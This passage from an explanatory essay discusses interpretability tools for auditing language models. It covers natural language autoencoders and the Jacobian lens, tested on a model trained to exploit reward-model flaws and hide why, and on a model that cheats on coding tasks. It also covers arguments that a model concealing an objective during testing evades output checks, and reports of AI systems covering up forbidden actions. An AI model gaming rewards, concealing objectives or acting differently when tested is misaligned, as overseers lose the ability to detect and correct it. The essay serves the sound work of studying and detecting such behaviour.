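They tested the method more systematically with an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had learned of 52 such flaws from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent questioned the model, used whatever other tools it had, and won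 if it identified the common cause of the odd behaviours.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool but no access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool clearly helped, but agents with it still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

Several details make the result less impressive as a test of open-ended discovery:

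- The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models.
- They had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals.
- The tool did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found.
- When agents could search only the early training data, which included the synthetic documents, search alone did well and the tool added nothing.

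Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. They found features for particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Both the autoencoder and the new tool were trained on generic text that did not include the synthetic documents. Peng and colleagues' case for discovery therefore needs a qualification, because a dictionary can miss an unknown concept that is rare or absent in its training text.

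The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. An auditor can check statements about the input against the input, but can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way. If a description of the LTE model mentioned a weak signal, the auditor would still need a swap to show that handovers depend on it.

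The method takes too much computation to check a model as it runs. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. The main stage of training the method for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a much simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers measure how a small change in an activation *h* changes the final layer's activations at the same and later positions. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

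*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Multiplying *J* by an activation, rescaling the result and applying the model's output weights gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts the model could put into words in general, rather than those that affect the next word in a single context.

In the model from the auditing game, the lens returned "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens at the start of answers to all three kinds of prompt tested, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version of the model trained without the hidden objective. The older logit lens, which leaves out *J*, returned neither word in the misaligned model.

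A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens ranked words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" highly as the model began to answer. These words were almost absent in a clean version of the model, and they still appeared after safety training had made the cheating model behave well in chat. The lens gave no such signal on prompts that did not involve coding.

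In both tests the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know this might overlook "reward" and "bias" in a list dominated by words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". Comparing the model with a clean version would help, but an operator who buys a finished model may not have one.

The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. It might return "weak" for Model B, but it can't return "serving signal below −110 dBm", which takes several tokens. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report a version that groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and gives little weight to the groups with poor readouts. In their tests, it found intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

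### What output tests can find

Thorough output testing might find many of the same faults with less work. An auditor who suspects that Model B relies on a weak serving signal can confirm it by varying that signal while keeping the neighbour's lead fixed. Testing 20 candidate cues with 500 matched pairs each takes 20,000 runs and no access to the model's internals. Nusrat and Nusrat also found the flaws in their radiotherapy networks by testing outputs alone. The experiments with internal tools also partly support this view, because the planted objectives, the misreported sum and the odd recipes were all visible in outputs.

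Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests cannot establish that a model lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a hidden objective after clean tests = odds before × P(clean tests | objective) / P(clean tests | no objective)

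Suppose the probability that a model has the objective starts at 10%, and a model without it always passes testing. If a model with the objective would reveal it in nine out of ten rounds, passing one round lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would conceal the objective every time, the probability stays at 10% however many rounds the model passes.

Concealment of this kind requires a model to recognise tests, and some evidence suggests that models do. Anthropic reports that natural language descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages aren't calibrated probabilities, and they don't show that the model was hiding anything.

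Seth and Sankarapu make a narrower argument than their paper's title suggests. They accept that output tests are often adequate for bias, specified kinds of robustness and showing that a model has some capability. A handover rule is close to these cases. A model that has learned a shortcut from recorded drives should also use it during a test, so the tester has to choose inputs that reveal it. Concealment is a more serious possibility with a language model that acts as an agent under a usage policy.

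Internal methods cannot prove that a hidden objective is absent, either. An auditor who finds no feature for one may have searched the wrong layer or used a dictionary that lacks the concept. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap. Some developers already give outside testers early access to models, and they want that access to include probes, activation swaps and comparisons from before and after training.

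In the original auditing game, Marks and colleagues had several teams investigate a model without knowing its objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the training data. This comparison cannot isolate the value of the tools, because the teams' access to the data differed too. Anthropic says that the tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data.

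The 2026 version with AI agents is a fairer test because the researchers could change the tools while keeping the data access fixed. Its results favour output testing for finding faults and internal tools for explaining them. Without the natural language descriptions, agents found about as many quirks but rarely identified the common cause. An operator choosing between two handover models may only need to know their faults, but knowing the cause is more useful for repairing a model or predicting how it will behave in a new network.

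The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have given up full decomposition as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to break models into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misaligned reasoning that models do not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

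Lindsey's reasons are relevant to the dispute about output tests. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was representing when it acted, or which part of the context drove its decision. Because the incident is already known, they can answer these questions without a complete list of the model's features.

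### Test models with known verdicts

Operators could settle much of this question by auditing models when they already know how those models make decisions. Jiang and colleagues propose building some test models that rely on a shortcut and others that follow the rule, then counting how often the audit is right. They point out that nobody can set the correct answer in advance for a live network.

A builder can make a shortcut model by training it on drives in which a weak serving signal always accompanies the A3 condition, then confirming on separate inputs that the model follows the signal when the two disagree. It is harder to guarantee that a model follows the rule. Training on data in which signals, offsets and layout vary independently makes shortcuts less useful, but the model may still rely on a feature that nobody thought to vary. Writing the comparison into part of the network by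 hand would make it more certain that the model follows the rule, but the model would be less realistic.

Suppose an auditor examines 20 models that rely on a shortcut and 20 that follow the rule, without knowing which are which. The auditor flags 18 of the shortcut models and 3 of the rule-following ones.

| Test models | Flagged | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with a shortcut | 18 | 10% missed | 1% to 32% |
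| 20 that follow the rule | 3 | 15% false alarms | 3% to 38% |

The intervals are wide because there are so few models. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the auditor would need to examine 59 shortcut models without missing any. The value of a verdict also depends on how common shortcuts are among the models that operators submit. If one in ten has a shortcut, and the search misses exactly 10% of those and wrongly flags exactly 15% of the rest, then 40% of the flagged models have a shortcut, and so do about 1.3% of the models that pass.

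These counts measure the certificate. Testing the live check requires models with a known basis for each decision, such as a model that applies the A3 rule to slow phones and uses only the serving signal for fast ones. The builder can then count how many sound decisions the check wrongly flags as shortcuts and how many real shortcuts it misses. The builder can also update the same model without changing its rule and count the false alarms that an outdated list produces.

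The auditor should also have to name the cue the model relies on, since flagging a model is easier than explaining it. A second group of auditors could attempt the same task on the same budget, with access only to inputs and outputs. If they named as many cues, the operator would have little reason to pay for internal access. The comparison would need several kinds of cue, including some that models picked up in ordinary training, because deliberately planted cues may be easier to find.
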